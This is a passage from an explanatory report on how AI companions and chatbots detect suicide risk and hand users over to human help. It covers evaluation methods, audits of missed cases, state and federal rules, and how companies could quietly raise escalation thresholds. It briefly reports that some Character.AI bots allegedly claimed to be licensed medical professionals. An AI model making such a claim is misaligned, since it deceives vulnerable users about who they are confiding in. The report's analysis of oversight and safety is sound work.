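The study also shows how staffing can determine a threshold. Clinicians reviewed the September conversations that the judge had flagged at least once in four runs but the classifier had not flagged. For the December conversations, the team required three flags out of four because the clinicians could not keep up with the false positives.

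### The ethical limits of a silent run

Suppose a company silently tests a lower threshold, and it flags a man the existing system does not, who has written a letter to each member of his family. Staff who review the results on Friday may learn that he was in danger on Tuesday and that nobody acted.

*Transforming sepsis management* points out that silent runs complicate informed consent and equipoise, which is genuine uncertainty about which option is better for a patient. The difficulty is greater for a chatbot than for a hospital, because Vanderbilt's patients were about to see a clinician who might have noticed the risk without the model, while the man may have told only the chatbot.

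A company can reduce the problem by leaving all existing protections on, keeping the run short and deciding in advance which flags are serious enough for staff to act on. Acting on those flags makes the results slightly less informative, but that is an acceptable loss. A company could also test the new threshold on old conversations, but it would then discover any danger even later.

Stamatis and colleagues used conversations only from people who had agreed to share their data for research, and such people may be more trusting than other users. The researchers also recorded the data without identifying anyone, which protected users' privacy but presumably meant that reviewers could not contact a person they were worried about.

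Companies have little official advice to draw on. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review that found no formal guidance for silent evaluation of healthcare AI.

### The missing evidence on outcomes

K-Bench, VERA-MH and SIM-VAIL all score what a chatbot writes. Nobody has shown that users in danger are more likely to reach help, or less likely to harm themselves, when their chatbot scores higher. Vowels and colleagues acknowledge that K-Bench did not measure help-seeking or clinical outcomes, and Weilnhammer and colleagues designed SIM-VAIL to compare models, not to predict any individual's risk.

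A chatbot with a higher benchmark score could have worse outcomes. One that asks careful questions about plans, history and support does well on K-Bench, but a frightened user may leave before answering them all. Another might score worse because it asks very little and gives a crisis number at once, yet more of its users might call. To find out whether a benchmark predicts outcomes, researchers would have to assign similar users to chatbots with different scores and compare how many users of each reach a person.

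No published study seems to have linked a chatbot's flags to users' health records or to death records. This is difficult partly because, as Vowels and colleagues note, general chatbots usually cannot verify who or where a user is, or confirm that the user received support. A company could ask some users to let it link their accounts to their medical records, but those who agreed might differ from those who refused. Asking users later whether they talked to anyone is easier, as the Koko trial showed. But most of Koko's flagged users did not reply, and users who have died or are in hospital cannot reply.

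Even a simple follow-up can be informative. *Cerina* reports a trial of a non-chatbot app for anxious students. At the start, the researchers referred 26 students to their university's well-being team because they had reported suicidal thoughts. Seven did not respond, ten did not need support, seven began working with the team, and two were getting help elsewhere. OpenAI could publish the same kind of breakdown for its alerts to trusted contacts.

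### Randomly comparing hand-over policies

Follow-up alone cannot show whether a hand-over helped, because the people flagged were already in more danger than other users. Random assignment solves this problem. For example, a company could show a helpline to everyone it flags, but alert contacts at a 10% risk for half of its users and at a 20% risk for the rest. The Koko and Dutch trials randomised the wording of a referral, but no published trial seems to have compared escalation thresholds in an AI companion.

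*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports a Vanderbilt trial that comes close to this kind of test, though in neurology clinics. The hospital's model flagged patients with at least a 2% estimated risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days. The clinician was randomly given either a pop-up alert or a note in the patient's file with no alert. Clinicians decided to assess suicide risk in 42% of visits with the pop-up and 4% of visits with the note.

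So the same flag at the same threshold had about ten times the effect when it was harder to ignore. But when clinicians chose to do an assessment after a pop-up, they documented one in only about half of those visits. Neither group had any record of suicidal thoughts or attempts over the next 30 days, so the trial cannot show whether the alerts protected anyone.

A trial would have to be much larger to show this. If 1% of flagged users would attempt suicide within three months, and a better hand-over policy would lower that to 0.8%, a trial would need about 35,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need only about 1,100 per group to detect a rise from 20% to 25% in the share who talk to a human. The chatbot in the million-user example flags 9,473 people a week, so it could find 70,000 participants in about two months if few people were flagged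 twice and everyone took part, but learning what happened to them would be harder.

*Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* (Stumbo, Hooker and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which clinics in three American health systems start using a suicide-risk model in waves, in random order, until all of them have it. The researchers compare suicide attempts within 90 and 180 days of a visit, for visits before and after a clinic starts using the model. A chatbot company could introduce a new threshold region by region in the same way, if it could get the outcome data.

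### Safety events in trials

Trials of dedicated mental-health agents should be a good source of evidence on harm, because the researchers know who is taking part and can contact them. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) compared Therabot with a waiting list in 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Staff stepped in 15 times because of safety concerns, including suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies from Therabot, such as medical advice.

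Therabot's users had unusually close protection. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians supervised every reply and that the trial excluded people with suicidal ideation, severe depression, mania or psychosis. Without those precautions, dangerous moments would probably have been more frequent, with fewer people to notice them.

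Researchers disagree on whether the Therabot trial had any adverse events. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* cites it as having none. Whether the 28 staff interventions count depends on the definition, and Olisaeloka and colleagues found no definition of an adverse event in any of the 21 chatbot studies they reviewed. Only two studies had formally monitored such events, the Therabot trial and a two-week trial of Woebot reported in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025). The Woebot trial recorded four minor events, including a message about having a hangover.

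Excluding suicidal people makes a trial safer but leaves few cases for the system to detect. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues, 2026) tested a Spring Health prototype on 125 adults who had reported no thoughts of suicide or self-harm in the past two weeks. Ten set off safety alerts. Clinicians reviewed each alert within two hours and decided nobody needed a call. The self-harm alerts were about experiences such as panic attacks, the death of a loved one or feeling like a burden. The result gives some idea of the system's false-alarm rate but almost no information about its sensitivity. The Sona study included people with suicidal thoughts, and about a quarter of its users set off an alert.

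Counts of adverse events also need a comparison group. *A Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Inpatients With Elevated Suicide Risk* reports a trial of an app for people in psychiatric hospitals. The group that used it had 198 adverse events, and the group that used a control app had 200. In each group, the researchers thought that only five might be due to the app. The groups did not differ on the main outcome, the time to a first suicide attempt. The trial shows that this kind of test is possible even among people at high risk.

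### Why missed cases are hard to count

A company can check its false alarms by reviewing the conversations it flagged, but the missed cases are among those it did not flag. In the million-user example, the test misses 15 of the about 990,500 people it does not flag. If clinicians reviewed a random 10,000 of those people, they could expect to find an average of 0.15 missed cases, and about six in seven such reviews would find none.

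Finding no missed cases would prove little. The rule of three, an approximation, says that if n random checks find no cases, the true rate is probably below 3 ÷ n. Here that limit is 0.03%, or up to 297 missed people among those not flagged, so the audit would be compatible with a sensitivity anywhere from about 83% to 100%.

The same problem affects the most reassuring result from Ash. Stamatis and colleagues had clinicians review a random 600 of the 20,000 conversations without knowing what the software had flagged. Six showed suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six. By the rule of three, Ash failed to give needed crisis resources in at most about 0.5% of all conversations. But only 1% of the conversations showed any risk, so Ash could still be failing in up to about half of those.

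An audit finds more missed cases if it concentrates on users who scored just below the threshold. Suppose the company divides the unflagged users into three bands by risk score and again reviews 10,000 people:

| Score | Users | Missed cases | Users reviewed | Missed cases the audit can expect to find | Weight of each case found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 10,000 | 9 | 6,000 | 5.4 | 1.7 |
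| Middle | 90,000 | 4 | 3,000 | 0.13 | 30 |
| Low | 890,527 | 2 | 1,000 | 0.002 | 891 |

The audit can now expect to find about 5.5 missed cases instead of 0.15. The weight corrects for the uneven sampling:

weight = users in the band ÷ users reviewed in the band

Adding up the weights of the cases found gives an estimate of the total, which would average 15 over many audits. Without the weights, the company would apply the rate of 5.5 cases in 10,000 to everyone and estimate 548 missed people. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* (Rentroia-Pacheco, Bellomo and colleagues, 2024) shows how large such an error can be with a breast-cancer model. The full group of patients had 1.69 times as many cancers as the model predicted. In a sample with extra cancer cases, the ratio appeared to be 18.38, and weighting brought it back to 1.68. Sensitivity,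 specificity and net benefit needed the same correction.

This kind of audit also helps a company decide whether to move the threshold. In the table, 0.09% of the people just below it need help, well under the 1% at which naming a helpline becomes worthwhile. If the audit found that 2% of them needed help, the company should lower the threshold for naming a helpline.

However, the audit reveals very little about users with low scores. Even if it finds no cases among 1,000 of them, the system could still have missed up to about 2,700 people in that band. These may include the people whose messages the system is worst at interpreting, such as users who write in code. A second detector that works differently can help find them, as the judge did for Ash. Complaints from users and their families can also help.

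An audit of conversations can't find users who were suicidal but never hinted at it. Only follow-up would reveal them, and some are people no chatbot could have detected.

### Checking groups of users separately

A good overall result can hide a poor one for some users. Suppose 1,350 of the 1,500 people who need help write in English and the other 150 write in other languages. If the test catches 99% of the English writers and 60% of the others, its overall sensitivity is still 95%.

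Little published evidence shows how well chatbots detect crises in different languages or age groups. K-Bench and Verily's test used only English. Olisaeloka and colleagues found that few of the chatbot studies had evaluated performance across diverse groups. Weilnhammer and colleagues warn that simulated users are unlikely to capture how age, language and culture affect the way people express symptoms. A teenager's joke about dying and an older man's remark about being in the way may need different labels, assigned by clinicians who know how each group talks.

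These checks require roughly 60 people in need from each group to estimate a sensitivity of about 80% to within ten percentage points. If 0.15% of a group's users are in need, a random sample would have to include about 41,000 users from that group, so the company would again have to sample high scores more heavily and weight the results.

The company must also know which group each user belongs to. In the trial by Walsh and colleagues, race or ethnicity was unknown for 41% of patients, even though a hospital kept the records. A chatbot can usually identify a user's language, but the only record of age may be what the user typed when signing up. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* treats checks across groups as a core requirement of a silent run, and a chatbot company could sensibly do them at that stage too.

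### Retesting after every update

A test result applies only to the version tested. In K-Bench, for example, therapist-style instructions raised the combined risk score of IBM's Granite 4.0 H Micro by 17.9 points but lowered that of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super by 6.1 points in one setting. A company could change its instructions like this without replacing the model.

Even a small addition to a system's instructions may have side effects. Halfway through their study, Szoke and colleagues expanded ASTRA's instructions to cover potential harm to children. Its sensitivity to rude or inappropriate replies by the AI therapist was 79% before the change and 55% after it. The second figure came from different conversations and few cases, so the drop may be due to chance, but a company would want to find out whether it was before releasing the new version.

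The clearest check is to run the old and new versions on the same labelled conversations and look at each disagreement. Suppose both versions catch 450 of 500 crises, but the new one misses 30 that the old one caught and catches 30 that the old one missed. The sensitivity is the same, yet the newly missed cases might all involve teenagers. As with K-Bench, the company should keep some of the conversations secret from its developers and replace them regularly. It should also repeat its audits both on a schedule and after updates, because the estimates can drift if users change while the software does not.

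### What to publish

Researchers have agreed on reporting standards that would make such tests easier to judge. TRIPOD covers models that estimate a person's risk. Rentroia-Pacheco and colleagues explain that it recommends checking how well a model separates people with and without the outcome, how well it is calibrated and whether using it would be worthwhile, for instance by its net benefit. STARD covers tests that sort people into categories. Researchers who follow it should report how many people they included and left out, a full table comparing the test results with the correct answers, and whether they chose the cut-off before seeing the results. Both standards are relevant because a hand-over system estimates a risk and then sorts users by it. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* cites a newer guideline, CHART, which covers studies of chatbots' health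 advice.

Following a standard makes a report complete, but it does not make the system accurate. For each version of its chatbot, a developer should publish at least these figures:

1. The number of users, the number flagged, and how often the system took each hand-over step, over a stated period.
2. The escalation threshold for each step, and how much harm the company assumes a false alarm does compared with the benefit of a correct hand-over.
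3. Sensitivity, specificity and PPV on real conversations, weighted to match the platform, with their margins of error and a description of who labelled the conversations.
4. The estimated number of missed cases, with the number of unflagged users reviewed in each score band.
5. Calibration, shown as the estimated risk in each band beside the share of people who turned out to need help.
6. The same accuracy figures for each major language, for teenagers and adults, and for role-play and ordinary conversation.
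7. The share of hand-overs in which a human reached the user, how long that took, and what the company knows about the user afterwards.
8. Deaths, suicide attempts and other serious events that the company knows of, including harm from mistaken hand-overs, with a definition of what it counts.

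## Who checks the thresholds that companies set

Companies set their own escalation thresholds, and outsiders can rarely see them. A company has at least two reasons to change one quietly, because every flag sent to a human reviewer costs money and any decision about a suicidal user could end up in court. Stamatis and colleagues published the change when they raised a threshold to reduce their clinicians' workload, but a company would have little reason to disclose a change like that.

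### What state laws require

New York's law was the first to take effect. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires an AI companion to have a protocol that makes "reasonable efforts" to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refers the user to a crisis service. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day from a company that breaks the law, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. Companies must also remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human, but companies do not have to report anything to the state.

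The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), known as SB 243, goes further by requiring a company to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, publish details of its protocol, and use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". From July 2027, the company must also tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals it issued. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

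Oregon and Washington passed similar laws in March 2026, which Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, sets beside California's.

| Law | In force from | Standard for detecting risk | Yearly count of referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | November 2025 | Reasonable efforts | Not required |
| California (SB 243) | January 2026 | Evidence-based methods | Sent to a state office, which publishes it |
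| Oregon | January 2027 | Evidence-based methods | Published by the company |
| Washington | January 2027 | Reasonable methods | Published by the company |

If a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral, Oregon's law also requires the company to use clinical best practice to decide how the chatbot intervenes further. Gluck notes that the law does not define this extra step. Washington's law includes eating disorders.

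*Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (MultiState, 2026) counts a dozen states with companion-chatbot laws by the middle of 2026, although it names only eleven. All of these laws require a crisis protocol.

None of the four laws in the table sets a minimum sensitivity or a limit on false alarms, and none explicitly requires a company to disclose its threshold. A company could include the threshold in the published details of its protocol, but a general description might also satisfy the law. California's law uses the term "evidence-based" without specifying what evidence counts. A company could base its classifier on the five levels of the Columbia scale, which is well supported as an interview, and still choose any level as its threshold for acting.

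New York's wording is even more open to interpretation. Mondaq's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws* notes that the law does not define an "expression" of self-harm. The man who has written a letter to each member of his family never mentions suicide, so a company that failed to flag him might not have broken the law. The woman who is sleeping badly and missing work falls outside these protocols.

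General chatbots, which most people who confide in AI probably use, may also fall outside some of these laws. New York exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help, according to AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025). The maker of a general chatbot could argue that its product qualifies. Gluck thinks California's broader definition may cover general chatbots. McQue (*Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to get some key products exempted from state rules.

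It is too early to know how strictly courts will read these laws, since two of the four are not yet in force and California's first reports are months away. At least one state, Pennsylvania, has sued a companion company on other grounds, alleging that some of Character.AI's bots falsely claimed to be licensed medical professionals, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues*.

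### California's new rules for children

In September 2026, California added a much more detailed law for users under 18, called "Adam's Law". GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text. Most of the law's duties begin in July 2027. It protects adults only where a company applies the children's safeguards to everyone instead of determining users' ages.

This law does state an escalation threshold in words. If the company determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm by a child, it must do at least one of two things. It can notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless that could put the child in serious danger, or it can give the child a quick way to reach a crisis line. A company can therefore avoid deciding when to alert parents by choosing the crisis line every time.

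The company also decides which threats are credible and imminent. Clinicians often disagree about whether a risk is high or imminent, so two companies could apply the law in good faith and notify parents at quite different rates. The law may even give companies a reason to set a high threshold, because a company that seldom finds a threat imminent will have fewer parents to notify and fewer records to keep. Once a company has notified a parent of such a threat, it must keep any conversation that indicates a risk of self-harm for at least three years. It has the same duty if it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations.

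Another clause requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child's mental health, unless the chatbot is a regulated medical device. Asking a teenager about suicide plans and means is not a diagnosis, but a cautious lawyer might still advise against it. That would be bad, because chatbots already often fail to explore risk.

### Federal regulators and the wellness label

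The FDA has much more demanding rules, but only for medical devices. In November 2025, its outside advisers on digital health discussed a hypothetical chatbot that a doctor would prescribe to adults with major depression. By then the agency had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, but none was a generative AI product for mental health, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025).

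The committee wanted trials to measure how often such a device misses signs of danger, and to compare the device with something better than a waiting list. It also wanted the maker to keep checking for drift, a change in performance over time, and to give patients and clinicians a clear way to report harm. For the hand-over, the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) also suggests a button that connects the user to further help in one tap, and a plan for worsening symptoms that patient and doctor agree on before treatment starts.

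The advisers were more worried about a version that people could buy without a prescription and that would diagnose them by itself. They thought AI could not yet reliably detect suicidality or judge how severe an illness was. Their doubt about judging severity looks sounder than their doubt about detecting suicidality, which may be out of date. Chatbots have since scored close to 100% for recognising risk in K-Bench's simulated conversations.

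The committee can only advise, and in June 2026 the FDA still listed the November meeting as the committee's most recent. Even if the agency adopted every recommendation, most AI companions would be unaffected, because whether software is a medical device depends on what its maker intends it to do. A company needs to show the FDA evidence before it sells a chatbot as a treatment for depression, but it may be able to sell much the same chatbot without that review as a wellness product that helps with stress.

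Slingshot takes this second route with Ash. Its representative, the psychologist Thomas Hull, told the committee that Ash supports people with stress and relationship problems, and that users see repeated notices saying it cannot diagnose them. He argued that existing FDA guidance deals with the main risks of such products. Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, replied in effect that the distinction does not work, because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Slingshot's own data support her point, since about 1% of a random sample of Ash's conversations showed suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

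In the EU and the UK, the maker's stated purpose also largely determines whether software is a medical device, so a wellness label can have a similar effect. The EU's AI Act requires companies to make clear to people that they are talking to an AI, but it sets no accuracy standard for detecting a crisis.

The Federal Trade Commission can investigate products regardless of how they are labeled. In September 2025 it opened an inquiry into AI companions, and according to Axios it asked OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet, Character.AI, Snap and xAI, among others, how they keep children and teenagers safe. Through such an inquiry, the FTC could obtain thresholds and internal test results that the public never sees. But that information would only describe the products at one point in time, and a company could change its settings afterwards.

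### Oversight inside companies

Outsiders require so little that much depends on what companies check themselves. OpenAI does more of this in public than most companies. Its expert council on well-being advises the company but does not make its decisions. Clinicians rate ChatGPT's replies, and trained reviewers check conversations before an alert goes to a trusted contact. OpenAI has also published its estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning and the share of test replies that met its standard.

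Readers can learn little about the threshold from the figures OpenAI has published. The company gives no number for the level of risk that leads to an alert, describing it only as a serious safety concern. When it announced Trusted Contact, it did not say how many flags reviewers could handle, how often they dismissed one or what would happen if there were too many flags for the staff to review. A member of the FDA's committee raised this last problem, asking how to stop companies from claiming human oversight while employing too few people. Chase Chick, who runs a company whose chatbot hands difficult conversations to licensed counsellors, answered that regulations should require companies to have enough licensed professionals for their number of users and hold them accountable if they cannot keep up. Such a rule would address the motive for raising a threshold, but it would also raise costs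 for every company.

Some companies pay outsiders to test their models. Mpathic, a firm that advises leading AI developers, ran 300 role-played conversations about suicide on six models, using scenarios that 50 clinicians designed. Axios reports that the models dealt fairly well with explicit risk, worse with subtle signs, and worse still with eating disorders, which Washington's law will soon require companion chatbots to detect. It is a good sign that Mpathic publishes such weaknesses, but the companies whose models it ranks also pay it. Like most benchmarks, the test measures how a model replies and doesn't show when a company's reviewers get involved.

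### What a hidden change would look like

Suppose the company's reviewers in the million-user example cannot keep up, so it raises the threshold for human review. This lowers sensitivity from 99% to 80% and raises specificity from 99.2% to 99.8%.

| In one week | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Users sent to a reviewer | 9,473 | 3,197 |
| Of these, users who need help | 1,485 | 1,200 |
| Missed cases | 15 | 300 |
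| PPV | 15.7% | 37.5% |

The reviewers' workload falls by two-thirds, but missed cases rise twentyfold. The share of flags that are correct (the PPV) more than doubles, so the company could truthfully say that its flags had become more accurate.

The referral counts that states require would not reveal the change. They cover only referrals to crisis services, and the company could leave the threshold for those unchanged. Even if it raised that threshold by the same amount, the count might look normal. If each flagged user got one referral a week and the company raised the threshold halfway through the year, the yearly total for a steady million users would fall from about 493,000 to 329,000. But if the company had 50% more users than the year before, the total would be about 494,000, almost the same as in the previous report.

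Dividing referrals by the number of users would expose this, but California's law makes that difficult because the yearly report may contain only the referral count and the protocols. An earlier version of the bill required companies to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts, according to a California Legislature analysis, and a later analysis shows that the referral count replaced that figure. Reporting both figures would have shown whether a company had begun to act on fewer of the cases it found, although a company could still have lowered both by detecting fewer cases.

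Legal exposure can instead lower a threshold. A company that fears lawsuits over missed cases may find it safest to show a helpline number after every sad remark. Its referral count would then rise, which might look like diligence, while users learned to ignore the helpline number.

### Independent audits

An auditor could find a change to a company's threshold by asking for a dated record of every threshold, running the old and new settings on the same conversations, and reviewing some users whom the system had not flagged.

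California's law for children requires an independent audit by January 2029, or before a chatbot's release if that is later, and another every two years. Auditors can see whatever documents they reasonably need, and their reports must describe how the company tested its safeguards. But the law does not mention thresholds. An auditor who checks only whether the company followed its written policy could miss a change in the threshold, because a company can change it without rewriting a policy of acting on "credible and imminent" threats.

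The timing of audits is also a weakness. A company that raised its threshold a month after an audit might have nearly two years before the next one. The law requires an earlier audit only if a substantial modification increases the risk to children, and the company decides in its own risk assessment whether a modification does so.

Even if an auditor discovered the change, the public might not hear about it. The company has to post a high-level summary and send a fuller one to the attorney general, who can demand the whole report only for cause and must keep it confidential. Earlier drafts would have sent every report to the attorney general and required a yearly public report on the audits (CalMatters, 2026). Another version would have given researchers access to anonymised audit data, according to the California Legislature.

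Companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue do not need an audit until 2032. This probably exempts many smaller companion apps until then, even though companion chatbots did worse than general ones in Brewster and colleagues' simulations.

California's chamber of commerce and its business allies opposed the audit rules in a letter on the bill (CalChamber, 2026). They argued that there are too few qualified AI auditors, that audits could expose sensitive business information, and that the bill gave the attorney general too much power to write rules. The shortage of auditors is a real problem. According to Associated Press' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026), California has since passed a law to create a register of AI auditors, who must be financially independent of the companies they audit.

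The confidentiality argument is weaker for thresholds. Knowing that a company acts at a score of 0.7 would not help a competitor copy its classifier or a user work out which words to avoid. OpenAI has also supported more disclosure to the state than the law now requires. According to the California Assembly, it joined Common Sense Media in proposing a ballot measure on children's safety, and the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026) would have required companies to submit independent audit reports to the state.

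### Incident reports

Incident reporting begins after harm has happened. Under California's law for children, companies must accept safety incident reports from outsiders starting in July 2027, and the attorney general must open a public complaints system by 2028.

Reports would reveal a raised threshold slowly, if at all. In the example, the company misses 285 more people each week. If one in 200 of them came to serious harm and somebody reported each case, there would be one or two extra reports a week. The person reporting would know nothing about the threshold, and many families do not find the conversations. Reports are better at revealing a threshold that has become too low, because people know immediately when they get an unwanted police visit.

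Investigators could still learn from a single report if they could see what the system had recorded. For each conversation it checks, a company could store the risk score, the threshold in force that day and the action it took. After a death, an investigator could then see whether the system would have flagged the person under last year's settings. California's requirement to keep conversations doesn't cover scores or thresholds. It also often applies only once the company has found a threat or learned of serious harm, so records of the cases the system missed are the most likely to be gone.

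### Surveillance after release

Medical-device rules are designed to catch changes like this one. A device maker can agree with the FDA in advance on a "predetermined change control plan", which sets out the updates it may make and how it will test them. A company would break that agreement if it changed its threshold in a way the plan didn't allow. If it also had to report its false-negative rate regularly, as the committee's advice implies, its reports in this example would show the rate rising from 1% to 20%.

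But the company would usually measure that rate itself. Nicholas Jacobson, whose team built Therabot, told the committee that models change too fast for the FDA to test continuously, so developers should do the testing and the agency should audit their methods. Michael Abrams of the campaign group Public Citizen wanted the FDA to examine drift before approving a product, because he thought it too often approves first and looks for problems later. Zuckerman doubted that an understaffed agency could monitor products that change so often. Jacobson's approach is probably the only practical one at scale, but it would reveal a moved threshold only if the FDA specified which conversations companies must sample and included unflagged ones.

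Two MIT researchers, Leo Celi and a colleague named Hilel, proposed a check that relies less on the company. They asked the FDA to require an interface through which independent researchers, clinicians and patients could test a chatbot with simulated crises. If researchers sent the same 500 simulated conversations every week, they could notice a change in helpline referrals within days. They could detect a change in the threshold for human review only if the interface also reported whether each conversation would have gone to a reviewer. Testers would need to vary the conversations, because a company could try to recognise them and treat them differently.

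Of these proposals, such an interface is the most likely to reveal an unannounced change quickly. The chatbot would not have to be a medical device, so a state could require the interface for any AI companion.

### Protection from liability

Kaveladze and colleagues propose a safe harbour that would protect developers from some lawsuits if they followed agreed guidelines. This would address one of the two motives for moving a threshold, the fear of being sued. A company with less of that fear could let its chatbot ask more questions instead of showing helplines purely to protect the company.

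A safe harbour would not by itself reveal anything or change the cost of reviewers. It might even help a company hide that it had moved its threshold, because lawsuits are one of the few ways to force a company to hand over its internal records. Abrams similarly worried that companies could use FDA approval as a shield against claims by people their products had harmed. Kaveladze and colleagues want developers to cooperate with independent audits, but guidelines that covered only the wording of replies would still protect a company that moved its threshold to reduce its reviewers' workload and, as a result, missed 300 people a week instead of 15.

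A government could limit the legal protection to companies that keep a dated log of their thresholds, give auditors the scores of unflagged users and report any change within, say, 30 days. A company that moved a threshold without reporting it would lose its protection for every case after the change. The risk of liability would then give companies a reason to disclose changes.
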